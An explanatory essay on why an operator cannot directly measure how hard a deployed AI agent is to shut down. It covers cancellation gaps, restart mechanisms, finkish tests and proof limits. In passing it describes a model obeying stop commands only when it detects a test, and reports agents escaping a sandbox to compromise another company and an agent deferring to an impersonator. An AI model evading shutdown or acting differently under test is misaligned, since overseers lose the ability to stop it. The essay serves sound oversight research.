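# Why an operator cannot directly measure how hard a deployed AI system is to shut down

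## What does it mean to be able to shut a system down?

Shutting down an AI system means stopping all its activity, wherever it occurs, so that it does not restart by itself. This is easy for a program on a single laptop, but the AI systems companies now use are often agents, which are language models inside software that lets them plan a task, act through tools such as email, databases and payment services, check the result and repeat. The operator is the person or organisation that runs such a system and that others expect to be able to stop it. An off switch is anything that can end the system's activity, such as a typed command, a power cut or the withdrawal of its credentials (the passwords and digital keys it uses to access other services).

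A hypothetical retailer uses an agent to answer customers' messages. The agent holds credentials for the customer database and for the retailer's account with a payment company. It can grant refunds, which are queued for payment later in the day. When a case is complicated, it starts helper agents, such as one to check the delivery records and another to write to the courier. All of this runs on a rented cloud service that restarts processes when they fail. The parts of this example are ordinary. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, mentions a customer-service agent at the broadcaster SiriusXM that keeps account histories and has authority to make refunds.

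### One stop command

One afternoon the agent begins issuing refunds to people who haven't asked for them, and an employee presses "cancel" in the control panel. The agent's loop ends, and no customer gets another reply. The panel shows the run as cancelled, so this looks like success to the employee.

When an operator cancels an agent's run, a refund the agent was issuing may still go through. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the cancel functions of six widely used agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents. In each of the six, at least one set-up let an action take effect after the caller had seen the cancellation. The result depended on details an operator would be unlikely to ask about. In three of the frameworks, a tool written as a coroutine, which Python can interrupt, cancelled cleanly, while the same tool on a separate thread did not. The test programs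 were small scripts with no language model, so they show that late actions can happen but not how often they do in practice. Khan also proposes a fix.

The refunds already in the queue are a bigger problem. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes nearly this case. An operator receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the credential that started the work and sees the process exit, but a message that a remote queue had already accepted can still take effect. The confirmation shows only that one endpoint accepted or attempted a cancellation, and the exit shows only that one process ended. The revocation shows that one named credential no longer works, but credentials derived from it may still work, and other services may still carry out work they had already accepted. Zhu and Wang are arguing for their own protocol, but the counterexample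 doesn't depend on it.

Reid and colleagues list among their failures the case where someone terminates a supervising agent but the agents it launched keep running, "invisibly and ungoverned". They recommend that every agent pass the shutdown signal to the agents it started, and that each have a limited lifespan in case the signal never arrives. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) puts more weight on credentials, so that revoking the original grant also cancels every credential derived from it along the whole chain of agents. That works if services check the chain each time an agent acts, but it doesn't stop a payment that no longer needs a credential to complete.

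Suppose the employee notices that refunds are still going out and kills the agent's process. Within seconds the agent is running again. Cloud services of this kind commonly have a setting for how many copies of a program should run, and they start a new one whenever the count falls short. Killing the process lowers the count just as a crash would, which triggers a restart. To keep the agent off, the employee has to set the number to zero in a different panel, which may require somebody else's password.

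Even withdrawing the agent's access can be partial or complete. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revoking an agent's active session from removing its identity altogether, because a revoked identity may keep its registration and its trust relationships with other systems.

### Complete shutdown and robustness to removal

A system is completely shut down when all its activity has ended everywhere and does not resume by itself. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes what this requires for agents under test, and most of it also applies to deployed agents. The operator needs a record of everything the agent has started or delegated. The shutdown controls use that record to cancel running and pending tasks, switch off schedules, revoke access, and disable any saved instruction or changed setting that could restart the work. A separate check then looks for anything left.

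The order of the shutdown steps matters too. Lu's example is a program set to start a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Stopping the agent triggers the task, so the operator has to disable the task first.

Complete shutdown does not reverse what the system has already done, so the money that left the retailer's account is still gone. It also requires deciding what counts as part of "the system", which can be awkward. Zhu and Wang describe a worker process that serves two jobs, each with its own valid authority. Deleting the worker stops a legitimate job along with the unwanted one, but leaving it running may let the unwanted job continue under cover of the legitimate one. Lu notes that an operator with incomplete records may have to interrupt unrelated work to be sure of stopping the right tasks.

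A system's robustness to removal is how far its activity continues or returns when someone tries to end it. Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" to mean how well a model's accuracy holds up on unusual or deliberately altered inputs, such as whether an image classifier still recognises a road sign with a sticker on it. The two have little to do with each other, so the retailer's agent might fail when given a misspelt address and still be very hard to remove.

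### Four questions in one

"Can we turn it off?" runs together four questions that can have different answers:

- Does the system comply, that is, does it stop because it follows an instruction to stop?
- Can the operator enforce a stop whether or not the system follows the instruction?
- Does all the activity end, and stay ended?
- Will anyone decide to stop it in time?

Shutdown tests on language models mostly probe compliance, which has also attracted a good deal of theory. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) traces how philosophers and computer scientists have defined it. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues asked for agents that tolerate or assist attempts to switch them off, do not deceive their programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' ability to shut them down as they change. Elliott Thornley's narrower version asks for an agent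 that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad replaces the button with any request to shut down, drops the ban on causing such requests, and ties the conditions to stated circumstances, because different shutdown behaviour may be desirable in different settings. Under this definition, a claim that a system complies must specify the circumstances in which it does so.

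A failure of compliance alone can be fairly harmless. If the retailer's agent receives the message "stop issuing refunds" and carries on, the employee can still stop it by emptying the queue, revoking the credentials, setting the number of copies to zero and stopping the helpers. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains why this can work. A language model only emits a request, and a separate, conventional program holds the account and carries the request out. Closing the account or cutting the connection therefore halts the action whatever the model produces.

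The reverse case, compliance without enforceability, is easier to miss because every stop succeeds. Khan also tested Temporal, an engine for running long jobs, in which cancellation is documented as cooperative. A task that regularly reports back to the engine receives the cancellation and stops, but the same task without the reports completes its action after the caller has seen the cancellation. An operator whose tasks all report back, and who has no other off switch, will discover the problem only when a task stops reporting. Ready compliance also does not mean that the right person is in control. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

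A shutdown can fail only because it is incomplete. In a variation of the retailer example, the employee acts within a minute, the agent obeys, and the operator could have forced it to stop if it hadn't. But the refunds in the queue still go out that evening.

The decision to stop a system can also fail on its own, and the clearest example involves no AI. Perez describes a man who fell at the foot of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, on 27 February 2026. The steps caught his shirt and tightened it around his throat. Anyone could have pressed the marked stop button beside him, but riders passed for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another person that July, it was stopped within about two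 minutes. Training and a clear rule don't guarantee that people will act either. Pilots must abandon an unstable landing approach and go around, but only about 3% of unstable approaches end that way, according to a Flight Safety Foundation figure that Perez cites. At the retailer, the person who sees the refunds at three in the morning may have no authority to take customer service offline while whoever does is asleep.

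### What makes a system hard to unplug

Officials at the British foreign ministry once asked Oliver Sourbut, who has worked in software engineering, whether we can just unplug AI if it gets too dangerous. His reply, *Can't we just unplug it?*, lists six properties that make any system harder to unplug. Different properties are relevant to different ones of the four questions.

Rapidity, imperceptibility and dependence mostly delay or prevent the decision to shut a system down. Rapidity means that a system gains power or does its damage faster than anyone can react, as a flash flood does, even if the off switch is within reach. Imperceptibility means that people fail to notice the system's growing power, or notice it but miss the harm. Dependence means that other valuable things rely on the system, as they do on a bank that is too big to fail, so removing it does harm and gives those who would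 be hurt a reason to oppose the removal. A retailer that has let its human customer-service staff go faces a small version of this problem. Sourbut adds that dependence makes it unclear who the "we" in "can we unplug it" refers to.

The other properties make the shutdown itself harder. Sourbut uses "robustness" in a narrower sense, to mean redundancy. If a system has several points of failure, anyone trying to shut it down has to find and deal with every one. Defence covers anything a system can use against an attempt to disable it, from cyberattack to propaganda to legal protection, including capacities it only holds in reserve as a deterrent. Expansionism is replication, propagation and growth, as with computer viruses and wildfires, and it tends to produce the other properties. Often the only way to stop the spread is to take away the resources it depends on, or to wait until they run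 out.

Sourbut says the list is incomplete and argues for it by analogy, so it can guide where to look but gives no way to score a system. Sourbut also expected dependence to matter soonest, and imperceptibility, defence and expansionism to arrive mostly with much more advanced AI. Expansionism, at least in the sense of spreading beyond the assigned machines, came sooner than that. In July 2026, as Perez recounts, OpenAI agents under test broke out of their sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain them), reached the open internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

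### Why engineers build it in

Engineers routinely build redundancy into systems, so it can arise without a rogue system. Sourbut writes that software engineers consider it a devastating criticism to say that a design has a single point of failure, one part whose loss brings down the whole. They plan explicitly for someone pulling the power supply on some of the machines. Redundancy makes a total outage less likely. If each copy of a service is down 1% of the time, and the copies fail independently, then two copies are down together 0.01% of the time. In general, *n* independent copies that each fail with probability *p* all fail together with probability *p*ⁿ.

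The same arithmetic makes the service harder to shut down completely. Suppose its activity is spread over ten places, and the operator has an independent 95% chance of finding and stopping it in each. The chance of stopping all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

Redundancy does not necessarily make a system harder to shut down, because engineers who build it usually build a central control too. An operator can then set the number of copies to zero instead of finding and stopping each one. This mostly holds for a well-documented service run by one company. But the retailer's control covers only the copies of the agent, and not the refunds that the payment company has accepted or the helper agent on another firm's platform.

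Recovery features raise the same difficulty because they exist to carry work across an interruption. In one test on Temporal, Khan shut down the worker process in the middle of a job and started a new one, which replayed the recorded history and continued the job without repeating the completed step. This is the right behaviour after a server crash, but it also means that a firm can't be sure of ending a job by shutting down the worker, because the job is stored in the record and any new worker could continue it.

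So a system can be hard to remove even if nothing in it resists removal. The retailer's trouble came from a payment queue and a restart setting, both working as engineers built them to, and employees have no reason to think about either while the agent is working well. Perez regards the possibility of resistance as what sets AI agents apart from trains and chemical plants, and resistance would make every one of these difficulties worse. Sourbut treats motive as a separate question from the mechanics.

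## Why does normal operation not show how hard a system is to remove?

Suppose the retailer's agent had run smoothly for a year before the afternoon when it began issuing unrequested refunds. The operator would have had a thorough record of how quickly it answered customers, how often it made mistakes and what it cost. The record would not have shown that refunds would go out after a cancellation, or that the agent would come back within seconds of a kill, because nobody had yet cancelled or killed it. The same would be true of almost any system, because robustness to removal shows only when someone tries to remove the system.

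### The argument

Philosophers call properties like fragility dispositions. A fragile glass is one that tends to break when struck, and it is fragile even while it sits untouched on a shelf. The argument treats robustness to removal in the same way:

1. Robustness to removal is a disposition. It concerns what a system would do if someone tried to remove it.
2. The disposition shows itself only when someone attempts a removal.
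3. Normal operation contains no such attempt.
4. Therefore, operating records alone cannot fix how robust to removal a system is.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), no actual behaviour seems necessary for an object to have the dispositions it has, and many objects differ only in what they would do. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to tie words like "soluble" to observation with the rule that if someone puts a thing into water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. He accepted that this rule doesn't settle whether a sugar lump that stays dry is soluble. Similarly, if nobody has tried to stop a system, an operator can't tell from operating records alone how hard it is to stop.

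In probability terms, operating records support a good estimate of P(behaviour | no attempt), the probability of each kind of behaviour while nobody is trying to remove the system. But the operator needs P(stops | do(remove)), the probability that all activity ends if someone intervenes to remove it. The "do" marks an intervention rather than an observed event. *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions* (2021) uses causal networks, the framework this notation belongs to, to analyse dispositions in general. More records make the first estimate more precise but do not improve the second.

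### Two systems with the same logs

Two firms, A and B, run the same customer-service agent. Each runs one copy on one rented machine, with automatic restarts turned off. Each agent writes a line to its log every ten seconds, and a dashboard reads the log. Firm B also has a small program running at another cloud company that reads its agent's log. If no new line appears for a minute, the program starts another copy of the agent from its last saved state.

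For a year the two agents receive the same messages and give the same answers, so their logs match line for line. Then each firm kills its agent's process. Firm A's customers get no more replies, but Firm B's customers start getting them again about a minute later, from a machine that doesn't appear in the firm's control panel.

An auditor who saw only the logs could not have predicted this. If she starts out 70% confident that a system is like Firm A's, Bayes' rule has her multiply her odds by P(log | A) / P(log | B). Both kinds of system produce this log with the same probability, so the ratio is 1 and she stays at 70%, even after ten years of logs. If a kill always works on A systems and never on B systems, her estimate of P(stops | do(remove)) is also 70%, although the true value for the system she is auditing is either 1 or 0.

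The example is slightly contrived, since a second cloud account usually produces a bill. An operator who notices the bill knows that something is there, but not what it will do after the system is shut down. Many mechanisms that bring systems back leave no such trace. The retailer's restart setting, for instance, added no charge until the agent stopped.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves a similar limit for a verifier that can do much more than read logs. The verifier can put an agent in any situation and see what it does, up to a fixed number of tries. The paper constructs an agent whose memory holds *L* entries, each with *B* + 1 possible values, and which passes through every possible state of a full memory. A verifier that makes fewer than (*B* + 1)ᴸ + *L* − 1 tries must miss at least one state that the agent will reach. If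 the agent does something dangerous only in that state, the verifier gives it the same verdict as a safe agent. For a memory of ten entries with ten possible values each, the verifier would need at least 10,000,000,009 tries to avoid missing a state.

The proof needs an agent built to visit every state, so this is a worst case and doesn't show that ordinary agents are hiding anything. But it supports the remark in *Can't we just unplug it?* that watching a black box can't provide general guarantees unless one also understands how it works.

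### Crashes and planned stops

The assumption that normal operation includes no attempt at removal is a simplification, because programs crash, machines fail and firms take systems down for updates. If Firm B's agent had crashed in March, the waiting program would have started a copy and the two logs would no longer have matched. Real operating records therefore often contain a few accidental tests of removal, which are worth looking for.

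They are a poor sample, though. A crash usually hits one part of a system, whereas someone removing the system is trying to end all of it. People also choose when to make planned stops. Suppose the retailer updates its agent every Sunday at four in the morning, when no refunds are waiting, and all fifty stops so far have ended all activity. If a stop ends all activity only when the refund queue is empty, and the queue is empty for only 20% of the week, then a stop at a random moment has a 20% chance of ending all activity, compared with 100% in the record. The operator's maintenance also prevents some failures that would have been informative.

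### Why even a trial can mislead

An operator could instead remove the system and see what happens. The result is much better evidence than a log, but philosophers have found two ways a test of a disposition can produce a wrong result.

Philosophers found such cases while attacking a definition of dispositions that most of them had taken for granted. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) gives the definition as roughly that a thing has a disposition to respond in some way to a stimulus if and only if it would respond that way when exposed to the stimulus. Lewis credits the refutation to C. B. Martin, who published it in 1994. Martin imagined a dead electrical wire connected to a device he called an electro-fink, which makes the wire live whenever a conductor touches it. The wire is therefore live whenever someone tests it and dead the rest of the time. The device can also run in reverse,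 so that a live wire goes dead when touched. Lewis calls a disposition "finkish" if it would vanish as soon as someone tested it.

Firm B could easily build a fink by accident. Suppose it schedules a shutdown exercise, and staff send the stop command from a special account. A change-management tool detects the account and puts everything into maintenance mode, which suspends automatic starts. The agent stops and stays off, and the firm records a success. Before the exercise, the system would have restarted after a kill, but the exercise removed that disposition before it could take effect. In a real emergency, an employee kills the process from an ordinary account, maintenance mode stays off, and a new copy appears a minute later. A language model that obeys a stop instruction only when it classifies the situation as a test would be finkish in the same way.

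Some philosophers found such cases too far-fetched to count. *Minkish dispositions* quotes a passage in which Martin's device reacts "instantaneously", and causes don't normally work instantly. But if the disposition lasts for even a moment after the test begins, it seems to have time to show itself. Lewis answers that many dispositions take time to work, so something can interrupt them partway. A fast circuit-breaker is a real electro-fink running in reverse. It lets some current flow, but not for long enough to electrocute anyone. Firm B's exercise works the same way, because the waiting program needs a minute to react and maintenance mode switches on within a second or two.

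In a masking case, an object keeps the disposition during the test, but something else prevents it from showing. The standard example, from Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird, is a fragile glass in packing material. The glass is just as fragile, but it won't break if struck because the packing protects it.

Suppose Firm B runs the shutdown exercise properly, with an ordinary kill and no maintenance mode, but the second cloud company has an outage that morning. The waiting program tries to start a new copy and fails, so the agent stays off. If Firm B repeated the same kill a week later, after the outage, the program would bring the agent back, even though Firm B's arrangements had not changed.

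Finks and masks require different checks. An operator can catch a fink by comparing the system's settings just before the test with its settings during the test. Lewis's repaired definition suggests why this works. It defines a disposition by what the thing would do if it kept the property responsible for the disposition long enough for that property to act. Here the property is the rule that starts a new copy, so the test has to leave that rule switched on. This check doesn't catch masks, because the rule was also on during the outage. Schlosser argues in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* that Lewis's definition likewise handles finks but fails on masks.

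Lewis handles masks by specifying the stimulus more precisely. For example, a poison kills if someone swallows it *without the antidote*. An operator can likewise record that the agent stayed off after an ordinary kill *while the second cloud company was down*, but few people would take that as evidence of what the agent would do on any other day.

Philosophers still disagree about whether the object itself has the disposition in these cases. Lewis holds that dispositions belong to the thing itself. He imagines a sorcerer who will cast a protective spell on a glass if anyone strikes it. The glass is an exact duplicate of the others from its production line, so Lewis says it is just as fragile. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen argue instead that a glass in packing material isn't disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without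 the packing.

Any assessment of how hard a system is to shut down has to include its surroundings. Two identical copies of an agent can differ in robustness to removal because one is on a platform that restarts it and the other isn't. The operator cares whether the activity comes back, regardless of which component brings it back. Test results therefore don't transfer easily. A trial on a copy in a test environment shows how that copy behaves there, but the live system may have a different mechanism restarting it.

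### Reading the architecture

Besides reading logs, operators or their engineers can examine how the system is built. An engineer who looked through both of Firm B's cloud accounts might find the waiting program in a few minutes without stopping anything.

This is right, and it doesn't contradict the argument, which is only about operating records. Inspection can establish which components exist, which restart rules are active, who has issued which credentials, and what should happen after a kill. It can also find things that a trial misses. On the morning of the outage, the trial made Firm B's agent look easy to remove, but anyone who read the settings could have found the waiting program.

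Inspection can also miss things, because the engineer can read only what she has access to and knows to look for. She may miss a colleague's forgotten script or a courier company's retry rule. She may also misjudge how a component behaves. The results of Khan's cancellation tests depended on details that few architecture diagrams would show, such as whether a tool ran on a separate thread.

Components can also behave differently in combination. Franco and Gershenson report that agents which are provably safe on their own can produce unsafe behaviour as a group. In the case of shutdown, two services might each be set to restart the other. Either service, tested alone, would stop when killed and stay stopped. Together, they would keep running unless someone stopped both at nearly the same time.

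The language model is the hardest part to inspect. Its developer can read every number in it, but that is far from enough to know how the model will respond to a stop instruction in an unfamiliar situation. This uncertainty matters much less for enforceability than for compliance, because a power cut doesn't depend on the model's response.

So inspection and trial can each find some mechanisms that the other misses. A trial can expose a mechanism nobody knew about, and inspection can expose one that happened not to operate during the trial.

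### Known hardware with clear boundaries

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that disconnecting an AI system is often a practical and effective safeguard. If a model runs on known infrastructure, people can disconnect it, revoke its permissions or shut down its hardware.

They give three conditions under which the simple answer works. Someone has to identify the dangerous activity in time, the activity has to be confined to components that people can reach, and interrupting it must not create a greater hazard. A translation model on a single office server, with no network connection and no outside credentials, meets all three if the office can manage without translations for a while. Nobody needs a trial to know that cutting the power will end its activity, because they can tell from where the model runs and what it can reach, and a year of good translations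 would add nothing to that evidence.

The retailer's agent fails the condition about reachable components because some refunds are already with the payment company. Sienicki and Sienicki think that anyone judging the shutdown measures for a system like this has to look at the whole process, including whatever can continue after individual components are off.

The operator also needs evidence that the boundary holds. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox that was also supposed to be a clear boundary.

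### Can a proof settle it?

If logs are uninformative and trials can mislead, an operator might still be able to prove mathematically that a system will stop. Some well-known theorems limit what can be proved, but by less than people often suppose.

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that every non-trivial property of what programs compute is also undecidable. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

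The proof is easy to adapt to shutdown. Suppose a checker could tell, for any agent, whether it could ever ignore a stop command. For any program *M* and input *w*, we can build an agent that runs *M* on *w* in the background, obeys every stop command until *M* finishes, and ignores every stop command after that. This agent can ignore a stop command if and only if *M* finishes. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker can exist. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof of Rice's theorem, which uses the same trick of running *M* on *w* first and then behaving like a program that has the property in question.

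*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Corrigibility includes shutting down on request and leaving the off switch alone.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies the method to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. The paper defines containment as a control procedure that lets a program run if and only if the program won't harm humans, which requires a way to predict harm. It constructs a program that runs an arbitrary computation and harms humans if the computation ever finishes. Predicting whether this program does harm means predicting whether the computation finishes, which no general procedure can do. To apply this result to a superintelligence,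 the paper assumes that the superintelligence's program can simulate any other program and takes the state of the world as input.

This result is mainly about whether anyone can know in advance when to use an off switch, and it has little bearing on whether a particular off switch works. A procedure that switches off *every* program is trivial to write and would prevent all the harm those programs could do. It fails the definition of containment only because it also stops the harmless ones.

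Both theorems also concern only methods that must work for all programs. They don't rule out proofs about a particular program, which people write routinely. For example, a program that prints "hello" and exits will certainly halt. Alfonseca and colleagues mention formal verification, which means proving that software meets its specification. Engineers have used it in safety-critical areas such as train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that it would help with a superintelligence, because it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, and a superintelligence would have to deal with the whole world.

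*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should build a guarantee of alignment into a system's architecture, because no general method can check an arbitrary model afterwards. The architecture would include a constraint that makes the system reach a final state after finitely many steps.

In Nayebi's design, an agent scores its options separately for deference to humans, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, low impact and usefulness at its task, with weights that prevent usefulness from outweighing the four safety scores. Nayebi proves that in a simplified one-round game, this agent waits for human approval whenever it has that option. In a longer game with imperfectly learned scores, the probability of a violation has an upper bound. Nayebi also shows that checking an arbitrary agent becomes tractable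 if the check covers only a limited number of steps, and lists three ways of dealing with undecidability: restrict which agents people may build, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on layers of incentives, detection and response. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to accept the restriction.

Real computers have finite memory, so undecidability doesn't strictly apply to them. Franco and Gershenson show that safety becomes decidable when there are limits on an agent's context, on the values it handles and on its tools' running time. But the problem remains intractable in general, even for someone who has the agent's full description. They prove that it is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast method for any of those. This too is a worst-case result, and a simple control program may be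 easy to check.

I think the more serious limit on proofs is that they cover only what is in the model. The rules of Nayebi's longer game specify that choosing "off" moves everything into a permanent shutdown state. The theorem therefore supports the claim that this kind of agent would let people switch it off, but it assumes that switching the agent off ends all the activity, an assumption that failed at the retailer.

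### What "cannot directly measure" means

An operator cannot directly measure a system's robustness to removal during normal operation. Unlike response times, robustness isn't recorded in the log, and nothing in the log determines it. Even a trial measures only how the system responded to one attempt, made in one way, at one time and in particular surroundings, so anything the operator concludes about a different attempt is an inference.

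Inferences of this kind can be very good. A glassmaker who breaks a few glasses from a production line can be confident that the others are fragile too. An operator can likewise estimate how hard a system is to shut down by combining crash records, inspection, tests of copies and single components, and proofs about the simpler parts. The reliability of the estimate depends mostly on how closely what the operator examined resembles the live system, including its surroundings.

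The auditor from earlier, who was 70% confident that a system had no waiting program behind it, could ask to inspect the firm's cloud accounts. Suppose her inspection would find a waiting program 90% of the time if there were one, and would never report one that wasn't there. If she finds nothing, her confidence rises to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1), or about 96%, leaving about a 4% chance that the program exists and she missed it.

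## Why can looking after a system make its operator too sure of stopping it?

Few operators hire an auditor to search their cloud accounts. Most get to know a system by doing the routine work that keeps it running, such as restarts, repairs, renewals and payments. After a year of this, an engineer knows the system well and may conclude that it can't run without her. Stopping it then looks easy, because she expects it to stop by itself if she stops doing that work.

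Each time an operator restarts a system, she loses the chance to see what it would have done without the restart. She needs that evidence to check whether the system would stop without her care.

### A year of nightly restarts

Suppose the retailer's agent slows down during the day, so the engineer restarts it at two every morning. She does this for 365 nights, and the agent is running at eight every morning. The restarts may be necessary, in which case the agent would be down by eight if she missed a night. Or it might keep running without them, because the slowdown levels off or because the cloud service replaces the process whenever it fails.

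She begins the year 90% sure that the agent needs her, since it crashed a lot when it was new. "Needs us" and "runs anyway" both predict that the agent will be up at eight after a restart at two, so

P(log | needs us) / P(log | runs anyway) = 1.

Like the auditor who read only logs, she stays where she started, at 90%, however many nights she adds.

Then one night the restart script fails because a password has expired. Nobody notices until morning, and the agent is still running. Suppose the chance of this is 0.05 if the agent needs her and 0.95 if it would run anyway. Her confidence that it needs her should fall to

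(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.140 ≈ 0.32.

She learns more from one missed restart than from 365 completed ones, and she should now be about 68% sure that the agent runs anyway. If the same thing happened on a second, independent night, she should be almost 98% sure.

The size of the change depends on the two probabilities. An agent that needs restarts might still last a day or two without one. If its chance of surviving one night without a restart is 0.6 rather than 0.05, the engineer's confidence should drop only from 90% to 85%, and she would have to skip the restart several nights in a row to learn much.

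If the agent keeps running without her, the engineer can't stop it just by leaving it alone, as she thought she could. She may still be able to stop it in other ways. Even an agent that does need her could send out a day's worth of refunds before it failed. Engineers can deliberately make a system depend on them by giving it permissions that expire unless someone renews them, but nobody has done that here.

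Each restart includes a stop, so the engineer has stopped the agent 365 times, which shows that her stop command ends the process on an ordinary night. But she starts the agent again about twenty seconds later. Firm B's waiting program, which brought the agent back from another cloud company, acted only after a minute without log entries, so a twenty-second gap would never trigger it. The engineer would finish the year with a perfect record of stops and no idea that the program existed. She could also miss a faster mechanism. If the cloud service brought the process back after five seconds, she would find the agent running when she expected it to be, and would probably think she had restarted it herself.

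### Friedman's thermostat

Economists call a similar problem Friedman's thermostat. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) describes a thermostat that keeps a house at a constant temperature by adjusting the furnace. Someone who records the readings all winter will find that the furnace works harder when it is colder outside, and that the indoor temperature is correlated with neither the furnace nor the weather. A careless reader could conclude from this that the furnace doesn't heat the house.

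The analogy comes from the economist Milton Friedman, although another economist, Nick Rowe, popularised it as a general warning about correlation and causation. In *The Fed's Thermostat*, Friedman (2003) praises the US Federal Reserve for keeping inflation low and fairly steady since the mid-1980s, as if it had finally acquired a thermostat. His figures also illustrate Rowe's warning. Between 1988 and 1997, when dollars were changing hands increasingly quickly, the Federal Reserve held the growth of the money supply to 3.2% a year. When dollars began changing hands more slowly, it raised that growth to 7.5%. Inflation stayed low in both periods. Anyone who compared only money growth with inflation might think that more than doubling money growth had no effect on prices. Friedman's explanation is that the Federal Reserve had offset the changes in how quickly dollars changed hands.

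A version in Washington Monthly describes a driver who presses the accelerator just enough to keep a car at a constant speed over hills. The better the driver does this, the weaker the correlation between accelerator and speed.

The careless reader of the thermostat figures thinks the furnace does nothing, and the engineer makes the opposite mistake of thinking her restarts do everything. Both lack the same evidence, because neither has seen the house or the agent run without its regulator.

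### Closed-loop identification

Control engineers have studied this problem in more detail. They call whatever they want to control, such as a boiler, the "plant", and they call estimating its response from data "identification". In open-loop identification, the engineer chooses the input and records the output. In a closed loop, a controller sets the input in response to the output. *Identification in Dynamic Networks* (2017) explains that this feedback correlates the input with the disturbances that affect the output, which makes the plant's response harder to estimate.

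A small example shows how bad this can get. Let *y* be how far a room's temperature is from its target, *u* the heating above its usual level, and *d* everything else that affects the temperature, such as the weather. The plant and the controller follow

*y* = *a u* + *d* and *u* = −*k y*,

where *a* is the strength of the heater and *k* is how strongly the controller reacts. An engineer wants to find *a* by plotting *y* against *u*. But the second equation forces every point onto the line *y* = −*u*/*k*. If *k* is 0.5, the slope is −2 whether the heater is weak or strong. The engineer has measured the controller, and the plot seems to show that heating makes the room colder.

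The nightly restarts are even less informative, since the input never changes. The engineer would have a plot with only one point on it.

*Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) gives an example in which engineers can uniquely identify a system's parameters in open loop but not in closed loop. Whether they can do so in a closed loop depends on what they already know about the system and its controller, and on which inputs they can vary. The usual remedy is an external excitation, a signal that changes the input for reasons unrelated to the output. In the heating example, someone adds a random amount *r* to the heating, so that *u* = −*k y* + *r*. Solving the two equations gives

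*y* = (*a r* + *d*) / (1 + *a k*) and *u* = (*r* − *k d*) / (1 + *a k*).

Since *r* is unrelated to *d*, the covariance of *y* with *r*, divided by the covariance of *u* with *r*, equals *a*. The controller stays on throughout. *Regression techniques for subspace-based black-box state-space system identification* (2013) reports that several standard open-loop algorithms give biased estimates on closed-loop data but other methods work well on such data.

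A disturbance can also reveal a controller that nobody knew about. *When causation does not imply correlation* (2015) describes the Test for the Controlled Variable, in which an experimenter disturbs something that should change a quantity. If the quantity barely moves, something must be counteracting the disturbance, and the experimenter looks for whatever varies in a way that would cancel it. Killing an agent and finding it running a minute later is a crude version of this test.

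The disturbance must be one the controller can handle. If the retailer cut the power to a whole data centre, it might disable the restart rule along with the agent. The agent would stay off, but nobody would learn what happens when only the agent fails.

### The comparison that never happens

Psychologists who study how people judge their own influence use a measure called ΔP (delta P):

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action).

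If a service is up on 99% of the days when someone restarts it and on 60% of the days when nobody does, ΔP is 0.39. If it is up on 99% of days either way, ΔP is 0 and the restarts make no difference.

Someone who always acts cannot estimate the second probability, because there are no days without action to count. The engineer knows that P(running | restart) is close to 1, but she cannot tell from her log whether P(running | no restart) is 0, 1 or anything in between. So ΔP could be anything from about 0 to about 1. Experiments suggest that people in this position often overestimate the effect of their own actions.

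Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson (1979), in *Judgment of Contingency in Depressed and Nondepressed Students*, ran four experiments with 288 students, half of whom a questionnaire had classed as depressed. In each of 40 trials, a student chose whether to press a button, and a green light then came on or stayed off. Afterwards the student rated how much control the button gave, from 0 to 100. In the second experiment the button had no effect on the light, so ΔP was 0 for everyone. The light came on in 25% of trials for some students and in 75% for others. The students who weren't depressed judged the 25% case fairly accurately, but when the light came on often they believed they had considerable control over it. The depressed students were more accurate. Later researchers have disputed that difference, but it matters little here. Frequent good outcomes made people feel in control, which should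 worry an operator because a well-kept service produces a good outcome nearly every day.

In *Making the Uncontrollable Seem Controllable* (2011), Fernando Blanco, Helena Matute and Miguel Vadillo report two experiments in which participants could choose whether to act on each trial. The actions had no effect on the outcome, but participants who acted more often thought they had more control.

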